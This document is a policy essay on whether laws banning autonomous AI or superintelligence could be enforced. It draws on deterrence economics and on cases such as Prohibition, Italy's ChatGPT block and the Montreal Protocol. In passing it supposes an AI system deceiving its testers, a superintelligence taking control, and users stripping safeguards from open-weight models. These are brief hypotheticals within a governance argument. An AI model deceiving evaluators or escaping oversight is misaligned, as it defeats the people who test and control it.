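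Nuclear weapons are the most informative case because they offer a very large advantage but are fairly easy to detect and, for many countries, have a substitute. Most of the countries that considered building them did not, which suggests that inspections and alternatives can partly make up for a strong temptation. A defender of the prediction could reply that the countries with the most to gain did build the bomb, and that the treaty simply recognized this. That is also true. Laws might well keep autonomous AI out of the hands of most countries and companies, but the historical record gives little reason to think they would keep it from the strongest few.

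The prediction would be refuted if several states had knowingly left a decisive technology unbuilt for thirty years, and none of these cases meets that test. The ban on biological weapons looks most like such a case, but the United States gave the weapons up partly because it doubted their value, and the Soviet Union did not give them up at all. The prediction therefore still stands, but mainly because so few cases could have refuted it.

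The advantage a technology offers can also change while it is restricted. Guns became vital to Japan in 1853, encryption became vital to business in the 1990s, and reactors became more attractive when data centres needed power. Each restriction weakened afterwards. A legislature that wants a ban on AI to last would have to expect the same pressure and plan how to keep the rule in force when there is much more to gain from breaking it than there is today.

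### Where AI falls

AI already offers a large advantage, and developers can earn money from it at every stage. Maas observes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long and uncertain programme to develop and yielded nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Harrow can sell a modest purchasing agent this year and use the income to build a better one, while Teller's giant bomb had no customers. The only exception would be a system that endangered its own builder, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence.

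The obvious substitute for autonomous AI, in the second column, is AI that a person supervises. For many tasks, it is for now a much better substitute than 40-bit encryption was for stronger encryption, because a hospital that uses AI to order gloves can still get them if a clerk has to approve each order.

How easily regulators can detect a violation depends on what the law forbids. Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, asking whether each is dangerous, has both civilian and military uses, is a hard field to enter, and involves physical things that can be controlled. All four are true of nuclear technology. Encryption is dangerous and has both kinds of use, but it is easy to enter and involves nothing physical to control. Genetic engineering is also easy to enter, but it involves cell cultures and patients, which regulators can supervise.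 The internet seemed harmless at first, so governments could leave most decisions about it to engineers.

Vermeer concludes that AI could come to resemble any of these technologies. If dangerous AI takes great resources and specialised equipment, governments could adapt their methods for controlling nuclear material. If it is dangerous but cheap, he recommends learning from genetic engineering, where researchers helped to write the rules, and warns against repeating the government's long fight over encryption. He is sceptical of a moratorium on AI research without wide agreement about the risks. AI developers, including many signatories, ignored a 2023 open letter calling for one.

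In 2026, frontier training is close to the nuclear case, while an agent built on a downloaded model is close to the encryption case. As training becomes more efficient, a country that controls chips may start with something like nuclear inspections and, some years later, be trying to stop people from copying model files.

AI Impacts points out that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, so it is useful for judging a ban of that length but nearly useless for judging one of a thousand years. The group thinks a long-lived restriction would depend on convincing each new generation to keep it, even in a police state.

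Past cases also suggest that governments should act before a technology exists. AI Impacts argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because a country that copies has a working design and knows that the effort will be worthwhile. Five countries had nuclear weapons by the time the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the treaty had to let them keep those weapons. Scher and colleagues similarly warned that preventing the development of models that can automate AI research would be easier than stopping their spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that once such models exist, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips capable of running a dangerous model.

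## How far laws have reduced the harms they targeted

Most laws reduce a harm without ending it. A fair way to judge a ban on autonomous AI is to compare the harm people suffer under it with the harm they would have suffered without it. Counting violations can give a quite different result.

Suppose that without a ban, 1,000 hospitals would let Harrow's purchasing agent order their drugs, and the agents would make 200 dangerous mistakes a year. Under a ban, 900 of the hospitals use clerks instead and the other 100 break the law. The illegal agents make 20 mistakes a year and the clerks make 60. The ban has stopped 90% of the agents, but mistakes have fallen from 200 to 80, a drop of only 60%. A full account would also subtract the wages of the clerks and inspectors from the ban's benefits.

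Because enforcement costs money, the best number of violations is usually above zero. According to the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, the economist Gary Becker reached this conclusion in 1968 by minimizing the combined cost of crime and of fighting it. By this reasoning, a government could accept some illegal AI purchasing agents, but it could hardly accept even one uncontrollable superintelligence.

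Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a law, and their conclusions can depend on how they do it. In February 2021 Oregon decriminalized possessing small amounts of hard drugs, but not selling them. Overdose deaths then rose sharply. Noah Spencer (2023), in *Does drug decriminalization increase unintentional drug overdose deaths?*, compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and concluded that the change had caused 182 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. But fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, was spreading through Oregon's drug supply at about the same time. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, tracked its spread using police laboratories' tests of seized drugs. After adjusting for that spread, they found no link between the new law and fatal overdoses.

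Oregon made drug possession a crime again in September 2024. Zoorob and colleagues' account seems more convincing, because fentanyl had already raised deaths in eastern states that had not changed their laws. A worldwide ban on frontier AI would be much harder to assess, because there would be no country without the ban to compare with.

### The chance of punishment and its size

Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* is the starting point for the economic theory of deterrence. In its simplest form, a person breaks the law when

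gain > chance of punishment × size of punishment

Suppose Harrow would gain $1 billion by secretly building a forbidden agent, and the authorities have a 5% chance of catching Harrow. A fine of $10 billion would cost Harrow $500 million on average, so Harrow would go ahead. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it.

| Chance of catching Harrow | Fine needed to deter a gain of $1 billion |
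|---|---|
| 5% | More than $20 billion |
| 20% | More than $5 billion |
| 50% | More than $2 billion |
| 90% | More than $1.1 billion |

In theory, a government can save money by employing fewer inspectors and raising the fine. Becker saw that if offenders cared only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy would be a very small chance of a very large punishment.

A company cannot pay more than it has. If Harrow is worth $8 billion, a fine of $20 billion would take at most $8 billion from it, so the authorities would need at least a 12.5% chance of catching it to deter a gain of $1 billion. Legal limits on fines have a similar effect. Under the European Union's AI Act, the largest fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be 7% of that, or $1.4 billion, which would deter the same gain only if the chance of punishment exceeded 71%.

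The evidence also suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters offenders more than its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin refines this finding in *Deterrence*, arguing that the certainty of apprehension deters people, rather than the severity of whatever follows. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, draws on his work and describes the certainty of getting caught as "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. A review published by the research firm NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

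Harsher sentences might still deter crime where the police catch most offenders. Where the chance of punishment is close to zero, a longer sentence adds almost nothing to the punishment an offender can expect, so a study done there may find that harsher sentences had no effect.

### Deterring a few large companies

Much of this research concerns ordinary offences such as theft and drunk driving, and it may not apply to AI companies. A teenager stealing a car probably doesn't know the maximum sentence, whereas a company has lawyers who know the penalties and can estimate the odds of punishment, so it should behave more like the offender in Becker's formula. But the executives who decide to break the law may collect their bonuses years before the shareholders pay the fine. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime in 2016 and found the clearest effects where authorities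 combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. Single measures had much less consistent results.

Enforcement is easier because there are few companies. Police cannot watch every car, but a regulator with 60 inspectors could place ten in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. If that raised the chance of detection to 90%, ordinary fines would deter violations that bring ordinary gains.

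Superintelligence is harder to deter because the expected gain may exceed any penalty the law can impose. S. 5493, the Sanders-Casar bill, would let a court dissolve a company that broke the ban. But a company worth $500 billion might expect a forbidden system to bring it $1 trillion. Even with a 90% chance of dissolution, its average loss would be $450 billion, so by Becker's formula it would build the system.

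But the formula assumes that the offender keeps the gain. That is true of a company whose offence comes to light after it has profited, and false of one whose training run the inspectors stop halfway. If early detection removes the gain as well, the company goes ahead only when

(1 − *p*) × gain > *p* × penalty

where *p* is the chance of early detection. At 90%, the left side is $100 billion and the right side $450 billion, so the company has good reason to obey. It would obey at any chance above two-thirds. At 5%, it would expect to gain $950 billion and lose $25 billion. A law against superintelligence therefore depends heavily on inspectors arriving before the system is finished, and a larger penalty does little to replace them.

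Employees are easier to deter than their company because they stand to gain much less, and the company cannot build the system without engineers. An engineer who could earn nearly as much doing lawful work has little reason to accept even a 5% chance of 20 years in prison, an expected sentence of one year. If Nagin is right that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, a 20% chance of five years would deter more engineers, even though the expected sentence is the same.

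### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the Constitution forbade Americans to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks, though drinking them was still legal. People usually cite Prohibition as the plainest example of a law that failed, and *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive and open violation in most of the country. At first, about 1,500 federal agents policed 106 million people, or one for every 70,000.

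Illegal sellers did not report their sales, so economists have to infer how much people drank during Prohibition. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that normally rise and fall with drinking. They estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. An older estimate by the economist Clark Warburton suggests a smaller drop, in which purchases may have been 20% lower in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes prohibition, cites this reduction in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*.

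Both estimates compare Prohibition with the years before it, but consumption was already falling when Prohibition began. Several states had gone dry, and the federal government had restricted alcohol during the First World War. Some of the drop would presumably have happened anyway.

Consumption after repeal raises the same doubt. Miron and Zwiebel found that it was virtually the same immediately afterwards as in Prohibition's last years, and returned to its old level only gradually. If the law had still been holding consumption down in 1933, one would expect a jump when it ended. The law may have stopped working by then, or its effect may have continued after repeal because a generation had lost the habit of drinking and could not afford to resume it during the Depression. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) leaned towards the first view, concluding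 that Prohibition had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. One of his explanations is that Prohibition did not raise prices much, because sellers who were already evading the police also avoided taxes and regulations.

Health is a better test because it is closer to the harm Prohibition's supporters cared about. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, across states and years. State prohibitions had hardly any effect on these deaths, but national Prohibition reduced them by about 10–20%. This may be because people living under a state ban could still drink in a neighboring state.

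After the repeal of federal Prohibition, US counties could choose whether to stay dry. David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka, in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that infant deaths rose by roughly 2% in counties that allowed alcohol and roughly 3% in dry counties next to them. They attribute some 13,700 infant deaths between 1934 and 1939 to repeal. The dry counties kept their law but lost much of its benefit. A country that banned autonomous agents while its neighbours sold them would face the same difficulty.

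The evidence that Prohibition increased crime is less clear than its reputation for gangsters suggests. Emily Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that murder rates did not rise when they did so. She attributes most of the trend in murders to changes in the population. Prohibition still did plenty of other harm, including corruption and the imprisonment of people who sold alcohol. Most voters eventually refused to accept these harms, but Prohibition probably prevented a fair amount of illness, so it is weak support for the claim that a widely broken law achieves nothing.

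### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT, which was then much less capable than the agents of 2026. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to defer to the Italian government and immediately withdrew the service.

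The Garante's block on ChatGPT was a moratorium with conditions. Its notice *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people exercise their rights over that data, and settle its legal basis for training. OpenAI made changes, including new rights to opt out, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. DW quotes the Garante as saying it came back with "enhanced transparency and rights" for European users.

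The block therefore achieved some of its purpose within four weeks. The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine in March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* records. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The quick, certain loss of a market had already changed OpenAI's conduct. But Italy was a small market and the changes were cheap. OpenAI might have resisted an order to stop developing models.

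Economists used the block to study programmers' output, which the Garante had not been trying to affect. They compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries that kept ChatGPT. If output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France, for example, they would attribute the six-point difference to the block.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing website GitHub in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half for two working days, from about 24 to 12 in every 1,000 user-days, and then recovered. Three other measures of activity showed no clear change.

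Kreitmeir and Raschky's larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this one and reached a different result. It compared the four working days before the block with the four after it began for more than 36,000 users, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some work in the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting their time. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

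Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) thought a few days was too short to judge software projects, so in *Beyond Code* they followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages, their measure of learning, by 8.4%. The longer period makes this the more informative estimate of the block's effect on Italian programmers.

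Many Italians looked for a way around the block. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on a 0-to-100 index than they would otherwise have been. The average increase over the week was about 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed.

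Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so Kreitmeir and Raschky's initial conclusion that such bans are often ineffective goes further than their data. Bonabi and colleagues found lower output over four weeks, which would be unlikely if nearly everyone had got round the block. The block seems to have stopped some people and only inconvenienced others, but nobody has measured how many were in each group.

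### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which requires countries to phase such chemicals out, and every country has since ratified it. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, put the reduction in these chemicals so far at 99.5%.

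The ozone layer is recovering slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its earlier level since 2000. The 2022 assessment expected the ozone there to recover by around 2066. One year's hole is very little evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was small, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the next one peaked at 10.5 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed its size to the weather and still considered the recovery on track.

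It is better to compare the actual outcome with a world that had no Montreal Protocol. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. That probably overstates the treaty's effect, because the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments would surely have acted as skin cancer increased. But even if much less ozone would have been lost without the treaty, its benefit would still be very large.

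Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, by 2010, but some producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues announced that emissions had risen. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that emissions in 2014–2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, above the 2002–2012 average.

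Montzka's team could discover this without entering a factory. In round numbers, the air contained 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroys about 2% of that, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 70,000. Old refrigerators and foam leak some CFC-11, but they should leak less each year, so rising emissions pointed to new production. To find the source, scientists recorded when the gas reached stations in South Korea and Japan and traced the winds backwards. They concluded that at least 40–60% of the increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

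China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* describes the Chinese crackdown as a response to the studies. Global CFC-11 emissions then fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021) says the earlier rise was probably due to unreported production, which would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery if it had continued. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that emissions of CFC-12, a related chemical, have also fallen.

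This is a good record for a treaty with few inspectors, but a similar delay in detection would be far more worrying for AI. Emissions began rising around 2013, so the violation lasted about five years before anyone announced it. The illegal factories may have put as much as 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11 into foam and other products that will go on leaking. The ozone layer can recover from a delay like that because the damage builds up slowly and later emissions cuts can make up for it. Five years of undetected work on a superintelligence might be enough to finish it. A training run also doesn't release a gas that drifts around the world, so someone would have to be looking in the right place to detect it.

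The treaty's monitoring also has gaps. Scientists measure more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the air than countries report releasing. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments meeting in November 2026 encouraged voluntary sharing of data on the gas but could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing. The treaty also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials, and some of these escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

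### Why CFCs were easier to ban than alcohol

CFC makers could keep their customers by switching to a different gas, because people wanted cold food and working spray cans and would not notice the change. When alcohol was banned, brewers who obeyed the law lost their customers to bootleggers, because drinkers wanted alcohol itself and did not accept soft drinks as a replacement.

Some companies had a reason to support the law because a replacement was possible. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell the alternatives. The treaty also has a fund to help poorer countries make the change, to which governments allotted $695 million for 2027–2029, whereas brewers got nothing comparable when Prohibition began in 1920.

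The number of suppliers mattered too. A few dozen companies made CFCs in large chemical works, whereas anybody with sugar, yeast and a bucket could make alcohol. Italy had only one supplier to stop and did so in a day, but it had far less control over the millions of people who might try to get around the ban.

Visible violations make a law easier to enforce only if there are few enough violators to pursue. During Prohibition, people drank in public, but the authorities lacked both the means to prosecute so many people and juries willing to convict them.

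| What the law forbids | Suppliers | Substitute | Can the authorities see violations? | What buyers want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and selling alcohol | Many thousands | Poor | Yes, too many to pursue | The alcohol |
| Offering ChatGPT in Italy | One | Other AI tools | The supplier's, yes; the users', hardly | Help with their work |
| Producing CFCs | A few dozen | Good | Yes, after some years | Cold food, foam |
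| Training frontier AI | A handful | Existing models | Mostly | More capable AI |
| Selling autonomous agents | Perhaps thousands | Supervised AI | Yes, if sellers advertise | Finished work |
| Running an agent on a downloaded model | Anyone with the equipment | Supervised AI | Hardly | Finished work |

Much like the owner of a refrigerator, a hospital that buys Harrow's agent has no particular attachment to the technology inside. It wants gloves and drugs to arrive on time, so Harrow can keep it as a customer by selling a supervised version. If that version falls too far behind the autonomous one, the hospital starts to want the prohibited product itself, as the drinker did.

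Few companies train frontier models, just as few made CFCs, but it's much less clear that the AI companies would accept a substitute. DuPont could stop making CFCs without becoming a different company. A company whose investors have paid for superintelligence might not survive a promise never to build it, so it has more reason to fight the law in Congress than to break it in secret.

### Black markets and less careful producers

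A ban can make the remaining activity more dangerous. During Prohibition, bootleggers sold adulterated and sometimes poisonous drink. Some of it was industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had to make undrinkable by adding poisons such as methanol. Criminals stole this alcohol and tried to purify it. Customers who went blind from bootleg drink had little chance of suing the seller. Smugglers also preferred spirits to beer, because a lorry full of whisky was worth far more than one full of beer and carried the same risk.

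Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on two numbers. If a ban cuts an activity to a share *s* of what it would otherwise have been, and each remaining unit does *k* times as much harm, then

harm with the ban ÷ harm without it = *s* × *k*

A ban increases total harm only if the activity that continues becomes harmful enough to outweigh the reduction in activity. If drinking in the later years of Prohibition was about 65% of its earlier level, the average drink would have had to become more than 1.5 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. The fall in cirrhosis deaths suggests that the harm from liver disease did not rise that much per drink, though those figures leave out poisoning.

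Kurzweil's warning that a ban would leave dangerous work to the least responsible people fits this formula. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and a ban stops nine of them. The ban would increase the expected number of accidents only if the laboratory that continued in secret became more than ten times as dangerous, with a chance above 20%.

Developing AI secretly under a ban might well be somewhat more dangerous than developing it legally. A secret laboratory cannot invite outside evaluators, publish what went wrong or ask a rival whether it has seen the same fault. An engineer who notices that the system is deceiving its testers cannot report it without admitting a crime. But the laboratory would probably have fewer chips and no customers demanding a quick release, so it would move more slowly. For frontier training, a tenfold increase in danger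 seems unlikely unless the ban stops only the careful companies, which could happen if it applied in only one country and a reckless laboratory elsewhere remained free to continue.

The black-market objection has more force against a ban on selling agents. A commercial agent comes with some safeguards, such as refusing to order lethal quantities of a drug, and its maker can withdraw it if something goes wrong. After a ban, a purchasing clerk who still wanted an agent could download an open-weight model, remove any safeguards and run it on a desktop computer. If one hospital in ten did this, and the replacement was fifteen times as likely as the commercial agent to make a dangerous mistake, the ban would increase the number of such mistakes by half even if clerks at the other hospitals made none.

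Legal substitutes for a banned product can also cause harm. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce their use too. Restricting AI models above a compute threshold could likewise push developers towards smaller models, which are easier to copy.

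## How agreement about harm affects what a law can achieve

Many drinkers under Prohibition never accepted that they were doing anything wrong, whereas hardly anyone wanted to lose the ozone layer. It is tempting to conclude that a law against autonomous AI can succeed only once most people agree that such AI is harmful. People who argue this way often run together three claims:

- Law should forbid only what harms people.
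- Social agreement settles what counts as harm.
- Laws work only where people agree about the harm.

Only the last is a prediction about whether a ban would work, but the other two affect which bans a legislature should consider.

### Whether law should forbid only harm

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may use force against an adult only "to prevent harm to others". Neither the adult's own good nor other people's disapproval is a sufficient reason. This harm principle permits the state to interfere but does not require it to. For example, a baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker next door, but Mill thought society should allow this because competition benefits everyone else.

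The principle protects AI developers less than they might hope. Mill counted a "definite risk of damage" as well as damage itself, so a government can stop Harrow's purchasing agent from ordering drugs unsupervised before a patient dies. But he gave no figure for how definite the risk must be, which matters a great deal for superintelligence because estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty.

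The best-known challenge to Mill came from the English judge Patrick Devlin. In 1957 a government committee had recommended legalising sex between men in private, because it considered private morality none of the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, and that a society may therefore punish serious breaches of it, much as it punishes treason. His test was whether an ordinary reasonable person felt real disgust at the conduct. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when people break such rules. He compared the idea to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He also pointed out that a society can change its morality and survive. Parliament legalised private sex between men in England and Wales in 1967.

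On Devlin's view, widespread revulsion at machines that act like people could justify a ban even if the machines hurt nobody. Hart would want evidence of harm. Too few Americans seem to feel this revulsion for Devlin's argument to justify a ban. In a survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. A ban therefore has to be justified mainly by the harm it would prevent, and most of its supporters do argue for it on that basis.

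### Harm and its recognition

Lead was poisoning people long before governments agreed that leaded petrol was dangerous. In 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery making the lead additive, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. The US government held a conference on the additive the next year. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A federal committee studied the question for about seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. For the next forty years, companies that made or sold the additive paid for most of the research on its safety.

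The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983) found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in sales of leaded petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful amounts of lead as young children. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

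Leaded petrol was damaging children's brains before people agreed, in about 1970, that it was harmful. Their agreement affected when governments acted, not whether the petrol was harmful. The case also suggests that it matters who holds the evidence. AI companies know more than anyone else about how their systems misbehave, and they can keep evidence private, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research.

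The claim about agreement is still partly right, because a society does have to choose which losses its law will prevent and how much risk it will accept. If Harrow's agent puts four hundred purchasing clerks out of work, nobody disputes that they have lost something, but people disagree about whether the law should have protected them, as they would about Mill's baker. More research will not settle that disagreement. With superintelligence, almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be a harm, and the dispute is about how likely it is. Evidence could in principle settle that dispute, although it might arrive late, as it did with lead.

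### Whether people obey laws they disagree with

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reports that the best predictor of whether people obeyed a law was whether they thought breaking it was wrong. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and whether they thought doing so was wrong. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, whether their friends would disapprove, and whether they regarded the police and courts as legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. Legitimacy also predicted obedience after he allowed for the other factors, but fear of being caught added little. People tended to regard the authorities as legitimate if they thought the authorities had treated them fairly, even when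 they had lost their case.

Tyler's results suggest that laws can work even where people disagree about the harm. Agreement helps, since morality was the strongest predictor of compliance. But someone who sees no harm in an act may still obey a law against it because they accept the legislature's right to decide. An engineer at Harrow who thinks the fear of AI is nonsense might stop work for that reason.

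The evidence is limited because Tyler relied on self-reports and because obeying a speed limit is very different from giving up a trillion-dollar invention. Daniel Nagin, whose work on deterrence gives more weight to the chance of being caught, reviewed later studies with Cody Telep in 2017. They concluded that researchers had shown that legitimacy and obedience are correlated, but not that one causes the other. For example, a person who resents authority may both distrust the police and drive too fast.

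Law can also change what people think, which legal scholars such as Cass Sunstein and Richard McAdams call its expressive function. People learn from a new law what their neighbours disapprove of, and bystanders gain the standing to complain. In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed smokers there before and after the ban, along with smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet.

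| Irish smokers who | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen smoking in the pub on their last visit | 98% | 5% |
| Supported a total ban in pubs | 13% | 46% |

Smoking in British pubs hardly changed over the same period, so the law very probably caused the change in Ireland. Irish smokers obeyed the rule although about seven in eight of them had not supported it, and many later came to support it. Most non-smokers around them wanted the rule, and publicans risked a fine for ignoring it. So the people a law restricts do not have to agree with it, provided that enough of the people around them do. For an AI company, those people are its employees, investors, customers and suppliers.

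A law can also harden opposition. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analysed about a million responses to questions and tests of bias against gay people. In American states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias was already falling, and it fell roughly twice as fast after legalisation. In the 15 states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court imposed it in 2015, bias rose afterwards. Other differences between those states may explain part of the contrast, but it fits the Irish case. A law seems to widen agreement more easily where a fair number of people already agree.

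Bans on smoking in pubs also had the advantage that drinkers could smell the difference the next morning. An AI ban would have no such visible benefit. If it prevented a superintelligence from taking control, people would not see the disaster it had averted, but they would notice the medicines and software they were doing without, so the ban's success could well reduce support for it.

### The taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons

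States have also come to treat certain weapons as unacceptable, and two political scientists have traced how. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) begins with the Hague conference of 1899, where governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas. They agreed partly because no army had such shells, so they were giving up little. The American delegate refused, arguing that nobody could yet judge whether the shells would be crueller than other weapons.

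The ban did not stop Germany from releasing chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells, German officials could argue that they had kept to the text. By the end of the war both sides had used gas on a huge scale. But Price argues that the early ban had made gas a weapon whose use had to be justified, and that governments built on this when they banned its use again in 1925. In the Second World War the main powers held large stocks of gas but did not use them on European battlefields. Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation, but Price replies that the same fear did not stop them from bombing each other's cities.

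The exceptions complicate his argument. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Most of the victims could not retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation had prevented gas use elsewhere at least as much as the taboo had.

Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence alone cannot explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, because the United States also refrained against enemies that had no bomb, such as North Vietnam. She found that American leaders in the 1950s felt constrained by public horror at the bomb and resented it. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to remove the taboo. In her account, protest movements and countries without nuclear weapons created it, and later leaders came to share it. Scott Sagan and Benjamin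 Valentino (2017) doubt how strongly the public holds it. When they described an imaginary war with Iran to a sample of Americans, about 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

A law can come before or after agreement about harm. Poison gas was banned before there was agreement about its harm, whereas no treaty prohibited nuclear weapons outright until 2021, after a taboo against them had formed, and no state that has them has joined it. The Hague ban on gas is a mildly encouraging precedent for people who want to forbid superintelligence, because it is easier to give up something that nobody yet depends on. But both taboos mainly restrain use, and governments kept large stocks of both weapons for decades. An AI that does ordinary tasks, such as ordering gloves, also inspires much less horror than poison gas. Autonomous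 weapons are the kind of AI most likely to attract a similar taboo, and a survey by the University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured a treaty banning lethal ones.

### Laws passed in alarm

Public agreement can also be mistaken. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then become afraid of it, then pass laws they later regret. In his view, these laws favour established companies and go out of date, while older rules about negligence, fraud and property would have dealt with most of the real harm. He calls this fear a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for intense public fear of an exaggerated threat.

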